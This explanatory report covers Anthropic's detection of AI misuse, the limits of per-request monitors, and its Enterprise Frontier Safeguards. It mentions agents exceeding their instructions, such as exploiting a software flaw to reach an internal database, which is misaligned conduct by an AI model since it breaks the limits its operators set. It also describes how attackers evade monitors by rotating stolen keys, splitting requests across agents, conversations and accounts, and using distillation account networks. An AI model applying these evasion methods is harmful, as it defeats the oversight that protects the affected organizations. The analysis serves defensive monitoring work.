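Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several had gone on for weeks or reached many victims before the company disrupted them.

| Attackers | Known extent | How they hid or divided the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft group | Used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations | The requests appeared to come from the key's owner |
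| A French-speaking hacktivist | Ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform | Software rotated the keys and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Targeted roughly 50 organizations | A lead agent divided the work among many others and kept stolen passwords between sessions |

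Stolen keys are a particular problem for account-level monitors. The account may belong to an ordinary company with a long, harmless history, and the company's requests continue alongside the attacker's.

Anthropic says it investigated these operations and banned the accounts it linked to the first and third groups, but it doesn't say which monitor, if any, first flagged them. Its general page on the subject, *Threat Intelligence*, lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Any of these could have led to the discoveries, so there is no basis for crediting probes, and nothing suggests that SAE features were involved.

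Readers also can't calculate a miss rate from these cases, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can describe only operations it eventually found. Claude may have refused some of the requests, and monitors may have flagged others, before anyone connected them to a campaign.

Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic points out that these models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 launched only in June, so attackers had little time to use it during the period covered.

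### Why scoring one request at a time isn't enough

Suppose an attacker has stolen an employee's password. One agent asks Claude how to check whether a login works, another asks for a list of the databases on a server, and a third asks for a script that compresses files and uploads them. System administrators make the same requests every day. These requests are harmful only because of how they combine and because nobody authorized them.

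If an attacker's requests have wording identical to an administrator's, any monitor that reads only one request must give both the same score. The true positive rate then equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5. More training data or better features can't help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two. An exchange classifier reads more than a single request, but only within one conversation, and an attacker can run each agent in a separate conversation.

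Monitoring across requests can help if some requests are even slightly more common in attacks. Let r be how many times more likely a request is to come from an attacker's account than from an ordinary one. If the requests are independent, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker after n requests are

O_n = O_0 × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

Here O_0 is the odds that an account belongs to an attacker before it sends any requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as any other user to send each request, so r is 2.

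| Requests seen from one account | Chance that it belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 99% |

No single request is suspicious enough to flag, but twenty together are almost conclusive. Real requests from one account are related, so the evidence would build up more slowly. A monitor would also have to estimate r for each request, which is hard when attackers are rare.

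The calculation fails if the attacker sends each of the twenty requests from a different account. Each account then has only a 0.02% chance of belonging to an attacker, so the company must first work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) explains that people who copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and that many of their questions may be harmless by themselves. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data these attackers collect by 90% to 99%.

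### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Some business customers have an arrangement with Anthropic called zero data retention, under which it can't keep a history of their requests. Without that history, Anthropic's older safeguards checked each request separately and couldn't look for patterns across them. This left the customers with the most sensitive data least protected against attacks spread over many requests.

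*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began testing publicly in November 2026, as a way for enterprise customers to spot AI misuse. The customer stores prompts and replies in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems then search the stored conversations for patterns across requests.

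When the systems find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a case contains no prompts or replies, so the team can send it to other security software without spreading confidential text. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. The systems also look for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

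This could especially help with stolen keys. The customer's security team knows which projects its staff are working on, so it can recognize an unfamiliar task much more easily than Anthropic can. But if the systems search each customer's data separately, an attacker who rotates keys stolen from several companies would leave only part of the pattern in each company's data.

Pogorelec describes the monitors only as automated safety systems, which could use judges, classifiers, probes or a mixture. Pogorelec gives no detection or false alarm rates.
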